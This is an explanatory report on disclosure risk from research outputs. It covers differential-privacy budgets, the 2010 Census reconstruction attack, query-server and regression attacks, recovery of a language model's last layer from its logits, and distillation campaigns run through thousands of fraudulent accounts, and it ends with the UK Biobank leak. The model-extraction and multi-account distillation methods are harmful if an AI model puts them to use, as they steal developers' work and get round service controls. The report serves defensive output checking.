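This holds whoever receives the results and however many years apart they are released, because the proof requires no assumptions about the reader. It therefore covers the papers of 2026 and 2031, which a minimum count doesn't. An owner can set the largest total it will accept, known as the privacy budget, and deduct each release from it. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing a sum of money, because the more of the budget the owner uses to make one result accurate, the less remains for the others.

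Simple addition overstates the loss over a long series. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) sets out an improvement by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan. If the owner accepts a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, the total for k releases at ε each is

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For a thousand releases at ε = 0.01, simple addition gives a total ε of 10. With δ at one in a million, the improved formula gives about 1.8. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015) worked out the exact rate at which protection degrades when users choose each question after seeing the previous answer, as researchers do.

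These theorems show that the guarantee still holds for many queries, but is weaker by an amount the owner can calculate. This contradicts the HESA review's claim that the guarantee "only holds in the case of a single query". The review is right that an owner who wants to keep the guarantee strong has to limit the number of queries.

### Why few research environments keep a budget

Suppose OpenSAFELY had allowed a total ε of 1 for its first 5,000 released files, and each file had contained a single count. If the ε values are simply added up, each count would get an ε of 0.0002 and noise averaging 5,000. The improved formula, with δ again at one in a million, would reduce the noise to about 400. That hardly matters in a count of ten million vaccinated patients, but on average it would be larger than a count of 300 people with a rare disease. Real files contain many numbers, so the noise would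 usually be larger.

After the last file, the owner would have to refuse every further result from those records or give up the limit. *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (2017), which concerns records of US federal employees, points out that owners would have to decide who gets access and in what order. It predicts that any reasonable budget would run out sooner than the owner would like. Regressions make up much of the work in a TRE, and the paper describes using a budget efficiently over a series of them, each depending on the last, as an open research problem.

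Giving each project its own budget avoids a queue. *But Can You Use It?* (2024) proposes setting each budget from a list of the queries researchers need and the accuracy they want. It acknowledges that these budgets would be hard to estimate for complex projects, and that researchers are not used to working within such limits. A typical early OpenSAFELY project made two hundred job requests, which suggests that few researchers could list their queries in advance.

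Separate budgets also weaken the guarantee. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), only a single budget for all users gives an overall guarantee that rests on mathematics alone. With separate budgets, the guarantee holds for each group only if the groups do not share what they learn, so the owner also needs contracts that forbid sharing. This could work for a company's internal teams but not for published research, because anyone can read all the papers. If each of the 181 projects on OpenSAFELY at the end of 2024 had its own budget of ε = 1, the combined limit for someone who read all their results would be ε = 181, which is practically no protection.

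Some systems do enforce a budget. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) describes one that collects statistics from people's devices. Before a device runs a query, it checks that enough budget remains for the analysis and for each type of data the query would use, and refuses the query if not. The designers can calculate how much budget a query uses because they allow only certain classes of query. A TRE that accepts any program in R or Stata would have to work out how much budget each new statistical method uses.

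Output checkers also disagree about whether they need a budget. Ritchie's guide advises them to release a result unless someone can describe a plausible chain of events leading to harm. Wood and colleagues object that every output reveals something, that small risks accumulate, and that the traditional methods cannot measure the total. They criticise the 2016 guide to the Five Safes for assuming that many research outputs carry no risk. Ritchie's view is reasonable for one paper by a vetted academic. But the chain of events in the 2031 example begins with a paper that nobody has written yet, so a checker who considers only today's output will miss it.

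### What a language model's scores reveal about its weights

Published statistics can therefore reveal the records behind them, and something similar is true of a language model's answers and its weights. The model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. Before choosing each one, it gives every entry in its vocabulary a raw score, which engineers call a logit. It calculates the scores in one last step:

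z = W h.

Here h is a list of numbers that the model has computed from the text so far, and its length is the model's width. W is the last layer, a matrix of weights with one row for each vocabulary entry and one column for each number in h, and z is the list of scores. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, W has 409.6 million weights.

In a toy model with three words and a width of one, W might be the single column 1, 2, 3. A text that gives h = 2 produces the scores 2, 4, 6, and one that gives h = 5 produces 5, 10, 15. Every list of scores is a multiple of the same column, so an attacker who sees two lists learns that the width is one and that the column is proportional to 1, 2, 3. She can't learn the column itself, because the column 10, 20, 30 would give the same scores with h = 0.2 and h = 0.5.

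The same argument applies to the larger model. Each list of 100,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 columns. If an attacker collects lists for different texts, the first 4,096 will normally be independent of each other and every later one will be a combination of those before it, so the number of independent lists equals the width. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that the scores can never occupy more dimensions than the width. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) presented the same idea at about the same time. Computers store scores with rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore puts the lists into a matrix, calculates its singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looks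 for where they suddenly drop.

The same lists also reveal the last layer up to a linear change. The attacker obtains W G, where G is an unknown square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. No further scores can remove this uncertainty, because

(W G)(G⁻¹ h) = W h,

so a model with the last layer W G and correspondingly altered internal numbers would give identical answers. G has about 16.8 million entries, some 4% as many as the layer. Carlini and colleagues suggest a possible way to find it. Developers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and only the true W would consist entirely of the few values that this allows. But they add that the search is a type of problem for which no generally efficient method is known.

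In a model with a trillion weights, 409.6 million is 0.041% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to recover more. The last step is a plain multiplication, but the earlier layers pass their results through non-linear functions, so their weights do not leave such a simple pattern in the scores.

The attacker also has to receive a lot of data. She needs 4,096 lists of 100,000 scores, which is 409.6 million numbers, exactly as many as the layer contains. She can learn the width alone from far fewer, because slightly more than 4,096 scores from each list are enough. If a commercial service shows only the five highest scores, the attack takes longer but is still possible if she can push chosen words into the top five. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that she would need 25,000 requests for each full list, or about 100 million for the whole layer. Researchers have carried out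 versions of this attack on commercial models.

A researcher inside an AI company could reveal a model's last layer more easily than an outsider could extract it, and could do so by accident. The model produces a list of scores at every position in a text, so five texts of 1,000 words each yield about 5,000 lists. At two bytes a score, they take up a gigabyte. Whoever checks her results should treat a file of complete score lists as a copy of the last layer, even if she has labelled it as an evaluation.

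### A limit on copying but not on imitation

The last-layer attack has to receive as many numbers as it recovers because of a general limit. If a system releases N bits in total, nobody outside can use them to obtain an exact copy of something that takes more than N bits to write down, whatever the encoding or computing power. N bits can form only 2ᴺ different messages. If there are more possible checkpoints than messages, at least two checkpoints must produce the same message, and the receiver can't tell which of them it came from. With 3 bits, for instance, the receiver can distinguish at most 8 checkpoints.

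The limit is reliable only if the security team counts the bits correctly, and it could make several mistakes. It might use the size of the checkpoint as the developer stores it, although a thief may accept a rougher copy. At 4 bits a weight, the 140-gigabyte model would shrink to 35 gigabytes, which would take about 45 years to extract at JoSuA's 64 megabytes a month, instead of 180. A thief also needs fewer bits if she already has part of the model. If the company started from a model that anybody can download and trained it further, she needs only the changes. Finally, N has to include everything she can observe, such as log files, file names and error messages, because even a job that only reports success or failure releases one bit.

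With those corrections, the limit still protects weights far better than it protects a health record, because the secrets differ so much in size.

| Secret | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Whether one patient has a disease | 1 bit |
| One salary below £100,000, to the nearest pound | 17 bits |
| The width of a model, if it is below 8,192 | 13 bits |
| The last layer in the example, at 2 bytes a weight | 819 megabytes |
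| A model with a trillion weights, at 4 bits a weight | 500 gigabytes |
| The same model at 2 bytes a weight | 2 terabytes |

A limit of a few gigabytes would therefore be far too small for anyone to extract a trillion-weight model, while 17 bits are enough to reveal a salary. The owner of health records also has to consider what each result reveals in combination with all the others, whereas a company protecting weights can simply add up the bytes released over time. It should keep one total for the whole model, because researchers could pool separate allowances.

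The table also shows that some of an AI company's secrets are as small as a medical record. A model's width takes 13 bits, and a description of a new training method fits on a page. Limits on output volume don't protect secrets this small, so the company has to protect them as a hospital protects a diagnosis, by controlling who sees them and reading what leaves.

Differential privacy would be the wrong tool for protecting model weights, because it hides the contribution of any one record but preserves the overall pattern, which is what someone stealing a model wants.

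The limit also does not prevent imitation, because it applies to copies of a particular string of bits, and a different string may serve the same function. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of six-digit numbers would fill about four terabytes, but a child who knows the rule for multiplication can produce any entry without having seen the table. Language has no rule as neat as that, but it has many regularities, and a competitor's own model will already have learned most of them from public text.

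Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims for someone stealing a model. Fidelity means that the copy gives nearly the same output as the original on every input, while accuracy means that it performs as well as the original on some kind of task. Distillation, which mainly serves accuracy, involves collecting a model's answers and training another model to produce similar ones. A million answers of 500 words each take up about 3 gigabytes, or 0.15% of the size of the two-terabyte model, and the new model need not share any weights with the original.

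Finlayson and colleagues note that complete score lists make better training material than the answers alone. The word a model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the full list of scores, at 200 kilobytes, also shows how likely the model rated every other word. A company can therefore make distillation less efficient by releasing only the chosen words, but it can't prevent distillation without withholding the answers. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether attacks that recover actual weights endanger a developer more than distillation already does.

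## Attacks that researchers have carried out on data systems and models

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) at the US Census Bureau tested the theory of reconstruction by trying to rebuild individual census answers using only the agency's publicly downloadable tables.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. Most of them described census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, and some blocks had a single resident. Before making the tables, the Bureau swapped the records of some households with those of households elsewhere. It was much stricter about releasing individual records, publishing only a 10% sample and naming no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It assumed that combining people's data into tables protected them well enough.

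The attackers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables and commercial optimisation software. Each published count gives an equation, because the number of records with certain characteristics must equal it. The software looks for whole numbers of each kind of person that satisfy all the equations for an area. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, can be solved by hand in a minute. One table shows that the block has only one resident, who is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. A block of 16 people in Alabama needed more tables, but it also had only one solution.

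In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables. These records give each person's block, sex, race, ethnicity and age, with ages 22 and over grouped into bands. An attacker can prove that no other set fits without seeing any confidential data. Nationwide, 91.9% of the rebuilt records matched the confidential ones when the Bureau compared age bands, and 46.6% matched when it compared exact ages.

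To put names to the records, the Bureau's staff used lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that the Bureau had bought from four marketing-data companies around 2010. When a listed person's block, sex and age matched a rebuilt record, the staff attached that record's race and ethnicity to the name. They matched 166 million people, or 57.9% of the list, and the result was correct for 68 million, or 23.9%. They then repeated the test with accurate names, addresses and ages from the census itself, to imitate a better-informed attacker. They matched 97.0% of people and were correct for 75.5%.

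### How much of the match is chance

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with guessing. In the earlier version of the experiment they examined, 46.48% of the rebuilt records matched somebody on the block in exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched somebody 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives a match rate of 40.9% from guessing, not far below the Bureau's figure.

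The Bureau's match rate was also highest in large blocks, as it would be if the matches were due to chance. The argument is weaker for blocks with fewer than ten people, where the Bureau's match rate was just over 20% and random guesses of age and sex alone succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would assign different identities. Abowd and colleagues respond with a proof that 70% of blocks have only one solution when ages are grouped into bands. They also calculate that, across the country, any two solutions can differ in at most 20.1% of records.

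The Bureau's staff reply to the chance argument by separating correct guesses that depend on a person's census answer from those that don't. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of people are white, so a stranger can guess a resident's race with confidence whether or not she answered the census. Census tables breach her confidentiality only if they let the stranger learn something he could not have learned without her answer. The staff therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age band, and whose block had a single solution. The table shows how often an attacker is right when attaching a race and ethnicity to a name.

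| Whom the attacker targets | Names from | Reconstruction | Guessing the block's most common answer | Guessing in proportion to the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Bought lists | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone | Census | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| People who differ from their neighbours | Bought lists | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| People who differ from their neighbours | Census | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

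Ruggles and Van Riper were right about the population as a whole, because guessing does about as well as the attack. But for people who stand out on their block, guessing nearly always fails, while the attack is nearly always right when it matches them to a record. According to the paper's abstract, there are 3.4 million such people. Even with names from the census, the attack matched only 2.4 million of them to a record and was right about 2.3 million, less than 1% of the population. With the bought lists, it was right about 560,000.

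Ruggles has argued that a private investigator would give up after discovering that most of the rebuilt data are wrong. Most are wrong about exact age but not about age band, and a band is usually enough to identify one person on a small block. Ruggles and Van Riper also point out that age, sex and race are not very sensitive and are often available elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues reply that the census tables also cover other subjects, such as whether a couple are of the same sex or a child is adopted. They did not try to rebuild those answers, so that part of the risk remains an inference.

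For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted a system based on differential privacy that adds random noise to its statistics. When its staff applied this system to the 2010 records and repeated the attack with the bought lists, accuracy for the people who stood out fell from 95.4% to 21.7%, about the same as guessing in proportion. Swapping half the households would have reduced it only to 76.4%. The noise also makes statistics for small areas less accurate, which is why Ruggles and Van Riper wanted stronger evidence of a threat. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 restricts such noise, so the Bureau may have to find another defence for future tables.

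### Query services and regression servers

A system that answers questions automatically gives an attacker more freedom than published tables do, because she can choose the questions. Diffix, a product of the German company Aircloak, let analysts ask for any number of counts from a confidential database and added noise to each answer. Aircloak offered prizes to anyone who could break it. Aloni Cohen did so with Kobbi Nissim, who had proved the reconstruction theorem of 2003 with Irit Dinur. As *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports, Cohen and Nissim used arithmetic on customer numbers to pick out effectively random groups, asked how many people in each group had a certain loan status, and solved the resulting equations.

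*When the Signal Is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that infers a person's secret attribute from the noise Diffix added to its answers. Diffix fixed the noise according to the wording of the question and the set of people it covered, so repeating a question returned the same answer. The attacker knows a few facts about a man and wants to learn whether he has the attribute. She asks for two counts of people with the attribute, one worded to exclude him and one not, and repeats the pair many times, each time adding a different meaningless condition to both. The gap between the counts stays the same if he lacks the attribute, because both then cover the same people, and varies if he has it. On four real datasets the attack was right 93.3% to 97.1% of the time, with a median of 304 questions per person. Aircloak later changed Diffix to ignore conditions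 that affect almost nobody.

An attack like this needs hundreds of instant answers. OpenSAFELY's two human checkers would make it very slow. LISSY returns most results automatically within minutes, so it depends more on its logs and its users' honesty.

Regression servers, which fit a statistical model and return only the coefficients, can leak a confidential value in a single query. Suppose a server holds data on 5,000 firms, and the attacker knows that only the target has exactly 1,283 employees. She defines a variable that equals 1 for firms with 1,283 employees and 0 for the rest, and requests a regression of sales on that variable. The constant is the average sales of the other 4,999 firms, and the coefficient is the difference between the target's sales and that average. If the constant is £12 million and the coefficient is £38 million, the target's sales are £50 million. The regression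 easily passes ACRO's test because it has 4,998 more observations than coefficients.

A server can refuse variables that single out one firm, but an attacker can get the same result with a variable that looks ordinary. If the target is the only firm with 1,283 employees, she can use 1 divided by (the difference between a firm's workforce and 1,283, plus 0.001). This equals 1,000 for the target and less than 1 for every other firm, so a regression line fitted to sales has to pass almost exactly through the target's sales. Bleninger, Drechsler and Ronning (2011) tested such attacks on IAB's survey of German establishments in *Remote Data Access and the Risk of Disclosure from Linear Regression*. They concluded that an agency can easily block an attack like this once it knows about it, but can hardly anticipate every attack.

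Accepting only approved functions does not solve the problem either. In *Accessibility of Covariance Information Creates Vulnerability in Federated Learning Frameworks*, Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can recover individual patients' data using only averages, covariances (which measure how two columns vary together) and the ability to create columns of known numbers. Established systems such as DataSHIELD offered all three. Each covariance between a secret column and a known one gives an equation about the secret values. With 1,000 patients, about 1,000 such equations are enough to solve for every patient's value. Each answer alone is an ordinary summary of all the patients, so a checker would have to notice the pattern in the requests to detect the attack.

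### The last layer of commercial language models

The best-known experiment on a commercial language model exploited a similar freedom to choose questions. In early 2024 Carlini and colleagues attacked five of OpenAI's models, with the company's permission, using the access that any paying customer had. OpenAI's service showed the probabilities of the five likeliest next words and let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 words. The researchers raised four words at a time into the top five, alongside a reference word, and used the probabilities to compare their scores with that word's score. By repeating this across the vocabulary, they collected full lists of scores, from which they could calculate the model's width and its last layer.

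| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5 models. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage. The typical error in a weight was at most 0.0007, after correcting for a linear transformation that can't be determined from the scores. On open models of similar design, a random guess at the layer was off by about 0.02. The researchers then deleted the data.

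OpenAI and Google both changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack costs ten times as much if a customer cannot adjust scores and see probabilities in the same request. But they could also recover scores without seeing any probabilities, by raising a word's score until the model chose that word. Their best method for doing this needed 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25 when they could see probabilities. The only complete defences they describe are to stop customers from adjusting scores or to alter the model. A developer could add false columns to the last layer, so that an attacker finds a width of 1,024 when the real one is 768.

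Later work recovers more of the same layer. Most current models rescale their internal numbers to a fixed length before the last step. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that those numbers then lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into an ellipsoid. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives an algorithm that fits the ellipsoid to the probabilities a service returns. The fit shows how far the layer stretches each direction, so only a rotation remains unknown. For a model of width 4,096, that halves the unknown numbers from 16.8 million to 8.4 million. But each list of probabilities supplies only one equation about the ellipsoid's shape, so the attacker needs about 8.4 million lists, some 2,000 times as many as before.

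### How far whole-network extraction has got

Researchers can copy a whole network exactly only when it is small and simple. Most of these attacks rely on a type of unit called a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a network might have one input x and one unit that calculates 2x − 6 and applies this rule. Its output is 0 until x reaches 3 and then rises by 2 each time x increases by 1. An attacker who tries different inputs finds the bend at 3 and the slope of 2, and can work out the 2 and the 6 from them. A larger network has a bend for every unit, and the attacker has to find the bends and work out which unit caused each, layer by layer.

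*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) dates the breakthrough to 2020, when Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted fully connected ReLU networks from their numerical outputs. Their attack needed a manageable number of queries, but the time it took to find the sign of each unit's weights grew exponentially. Later attacks found the signs faster, and by 2026 they worked on some image classifiers. Other attacks used only the predicted label, such as "dog" or "car". According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), however, these label-only attacks rely on observing events that become exponentially harder to find as networks get deeper.

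When Carlini and colleagues studied language models in 2024, they described the earlier targets as networks of three layers and 100 neurons. They gave several reasons why the earlier methods did not work on language models. Language models take words as input, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to an input. They use smoother functions than ReLU and components such as attention, which lets a model combine information from different parts of a text. They are also much larger, and their outputs are less precise.

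*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) shows that even modest networks are still hard to extract. The researchers gave their attack access that no outsider would have, including the network's gradients, its internal activations and some of its true weights. On the largest artificial network they tested, the attack recovered 51 to 57 units in the deepest hidden layer when the network used a variant of ReLU, and none when it used ReLU itself. Their copies of two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes gave the same answers as the originals on 56% and 58% of images. Agreement was above 98% on their smallest artificial networks, but they warn that agreement doesn't show that the weights are the same.

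Some attacks target single parts of a language model. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) recovers the directions of the weights inside a feed-forward block, a part that processes each word's internal numbers separately. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks a newer design of this block. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention in a simplified setting and claims no immediate implications. In the feed-forward attacks, the attacker chooses the block's input and reads its exact output. A customer can't do that, because earlier layers determine the input and later layers transform the output.

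A researcher inside an AI company who studies a model's internals may well be able to feed chosen numbers into one block and save the results. Whoever checks her files should treat a large set of exact inputs and outputs for one block as a possible copy of that block's weights. They should treat complete lists of scores with the same caution.

### Distillation campaigns against public services

Distillation needs none of this access. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six methods in which the attacker sees only the text of the model's answers, not its weights, gradients or probabilities. Four choose questions from an existing pool, one fits such questions into templates, and one starts from a few questions and generates follow-ups.

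In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a US House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter described Chinese firms using third-party routers and unauthorised resellers to get round OpenAI's access restrictions.

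Eleven days later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies using internet addresses, account metadata, patterns of behaviour and reports from unnamed industry partners.

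The most persuasive evidence is how the accounts behaved. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its requests with ordinary traffic. The requests still stood out because they were numerous, repetitive and concentrated on a few skills. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers rarely behave like this. But the logs are private, so outsiders have to trust the interpretation of Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The logs also can't show how much the answers contributed to a rival's model.

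In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic accused, and claims that distillation is the core of their AI development. Some of its dates conflict. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only in August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but even then GPT-5 was not on sale in the period they give. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

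Critics also point out that the American companies are themselves accused of training models on other people's work without permission. This weakens the companies' moral position, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

### Why guarding the weight file does not stop imitation

A paying customer can imitate a model using its answers, without access to the weights, which stay on the developer's computers. Locked storage, vetted staff and remote execution all protect the weights from being copied, but customers still receive examples of what the model can do.

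A limit on output volume doesn't help either, because a public service has to send out so much text. If a million customers each receive ten 500-word answers a day, the service sends out about 30 gigabytes a day. In 17 days it sends out more than 500 gigabytes, the size of a trillion-weight model stored at 4 bits a weight. A total limit low enough to rule out copying would therefore shut the service down within 17 days.

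Limits on each customer fail for a different reason, which is that an attacker can spread requests across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported averaged about 670 per account. At 500 words an answer, that is 2 megabytes per account, far less than the 64 megabytes a month that JoSuA allows a single project. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats this use of many accounts as the modern form of the threat. The developer therefore has to work out which accounts belong together.

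The American agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, share what they find with each other and with cloud providers, and alter their answers to suspected imitators. If a company suspects the wrong customer, it will be selling her worse answers without telling her.

Job submission would slow down a company researcher who collected a model's answers to imitate it, but would not stop her. JoSuA's monthly limit would allow her to take out about 21,000 answers of 500 words, so she would need seven months to collect as many as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. She would also have to get them past the person who checks her results, and a file of 21,000 complete answers is easier to notice than figures hidden in the last digits of a table. But a researcher who studies how a model writes may have a good reason to ask for such a file, so the checker would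 need to know the purpose of the project.

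## Leaks by people who had permission

In April 2026, sellers on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, offered health records from UK Biobank. As far as UK Biobank could establish, people had logged in to its research platform through approved researchers' accounts and taken the records out as if they were results, which required no advanced mathematics.

UK Biobank is a charity that recruited 500,000 British volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health since. It holds their questionnaires, physical measurements, genome sequences and linked medical records. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, according to the BMJ editorial *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. The fullest account of the incident is a report by the charity's Oversight Committee, which UK Biobank (2026) published in June.

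### The listings on Xianyu

UK Biobank learned of the sale on 14 April from an anonymous e-mail, presumably from a researcher in China. Its staff then looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free, but three seemed to offer participants' records. The staff posed as a buyer to get a sample of one dataset. They traced the listings by comparing what the sellers showed with the records each research project had received.

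| Listing | Project it led to | The institution's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login and exported records |
| 2 | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with the China-Japan Union Hospital | None for the screenshot in the listing; a dataset linked to the seller came from another project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital |
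| 3 | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered used a registered researcher's account and exported records |

One seller claimed to have records on all 500,000 participants. A minister told the House of Commons that the data could include gender, age, month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and measures from biological samples (Times Higher Education, *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, 2026). The files had no names, addresses or NHS numbers. UK Biobank knows of no case in which anyone has identified a participant without that participant's help, but it accepts that a determined person could identify someone by combining the data with other information.

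A second anonymous tip, on 25 April, concerned MUMDATA, a Chinese platform that teaches medical data analysis. UK Biobank's staff traced a screenshot in MUMDATA's training materials to a project at Soochow University. They could not link the sample dataset that came with the tip to any project.

### How protected records became results

From 2012, UK Biobank sent researchers copies of its data. It opened an online platform in 2021, mainly because the genome sequences were too large to send. In 2024, it made the platform the normal place to work. By the end of August 2024, it had marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable, including those in thousands of existing project workspaces.

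The mark protected the file but not the information in it. A researcher's program could open a protected table, delete a column and save the remaining rows under a new name. The platform treated the new file as her own work and let her download it, because researchers need to take out results to publish them. UK Biobank's rules and training forbade saving participants' records as results, but neither staff nor software checked what the files contained. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases people modified the records before exporting them.

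Extending the mark to every file computed from protected data would not have worked, because legitimate results are computed from the same data and nothing could have left the platform. An owner who lets results out has to inspect them or limit how much leaves. The same applies to model weights. A program that can read a checkpoint can also save it at lower precision under another name, and a ban on copying checkpoint files would not cover the new file.

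UK Biobank describes its controls in terms of the Five Safes, and its report lists the review of researchers' publications under "safe outputs". Such a review may catch a table that reveals too much, but it happens after the files have left UK Biobank, and somebody who sells records has no reason to publish a paper. Culnane and colleagues had complained that an organisation can declare itself safe under the framework without stating when its protections fail, and UK Biobank's listing of publication review is a good example.

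UK Biobank knew about the gap in output checking. In 2024 Wellcome gave it a grant partly for an automated output check. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until a check was in place, but it left half a million people's other health data there. In February 2026 UK Biobank (2026) invited bids for a system to check that files leaving the platform contain no individual records. In March medConfidential pointed out, in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), that the charity claimed to run a TRE "seemingly without output checking".

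UK Biobank cites its size in its defence. Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. In a House of Lords debate on 28 April, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), the government answered that the size explains part of the failure but does not excuse it, since others had built secure platforms. medConfidential is harsher, arguing in *reply to smc exchange* (2026) that in 2024 UK Biobank merely swapped one download service for another.

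The committee also argues in its report that nobody in 2012 had the software that today's secure platforms rely on. That is fair for genetic files, but ONS had been checking researchers' tables in its laboratory since 2004, and LISSY is even older. A simple program that searched outgoing files for UK Biobank's identifiers might also have blocked the table in listing 2, since the screenshot still showed them, at least until thieves learned to replace them.

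### Borrowed accounts

According to the institutions, the person who exported the records had never been registered in two of the three cases. UK Biobank checks each researcher's background, compares names with sanctions lists and requires training, but none of this applied to someone using a colleague's screen.

Two-factor login, which asks for a code from the user's phone as well as a password, stops a stranger who has stolen the password, but not a colleague if the account holder reads out the code. Automatic logout after a few idle minutes helps against people who find an unattended computer, but not against people who have permission to use it. Statistics Netherlands' biometric login is harder to lend, but the registered user can still log in and let someone else use the computer.

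Job submission limits the damage better, because somebody who borrows a LISSY or OpenSAFELY account can send in code but still receives only what the system or its checkers allow. The log would show the account holder's name instead of the borrower's, so it would deter the borrower less. An account holder who had not agreed to share her account might notice jobs she hadn't run if the system listed them for her.

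An AI company should therefore assume that some accounts will have more than one user. It can ask staff to approve large or unusual jobs in person, and it can discipline people for lending accounts even when nothing leaks. But the output check has to work regardless of who is using the account.

### What the investigators could not verify

The committee warns that its account relies heavily on what the institutions and their lead researchers told it, which it had little chance to check. The institutions had an interest in blaming the sale on an unregistered student or a temporary worker rather than on a researcher they had vouched for. The platform's logs can't show who was responsible, because they look the same whether an account is used by its owner or by someone who borrowed it. The committee also does not know who the sellers were working for or why they sold the data.

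UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through the listings, but the evidence for this is weak. Some sellers could evidently supply real data. A company that UK Biobank hired obtained five datasets linked to the listings, and although four held only public statistics, one held real participants' records. The lead researcher at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital had also contacted a seller, and then examined a dataset that turned out to be genuine.

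The review was not fully independent either. According to UK Biobank, the committee consisted of three of its trustees, two outside members of its information governance committee and an independent security expert. The committee's report treats the expert as an adviser, not a member. Two members interviewed seven executives, including the general counsel, who was also the committee's secretary. Even so, the committee wrote frankly about the missing check and the slow response, and few organisations publish this much about a leak.

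### Closure and the terms for reopening

UK Biobank told ministers on 20 April and its full board a day later. On 23 April it shut the platform, which stopped all running analyses, and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. Alibaba removed the listings and set up automatic searches for new ones. UK Biobank banned the four hospitals in the table whose projects it had linked to the listings, and left the Shanghai project under investigation. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants it could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

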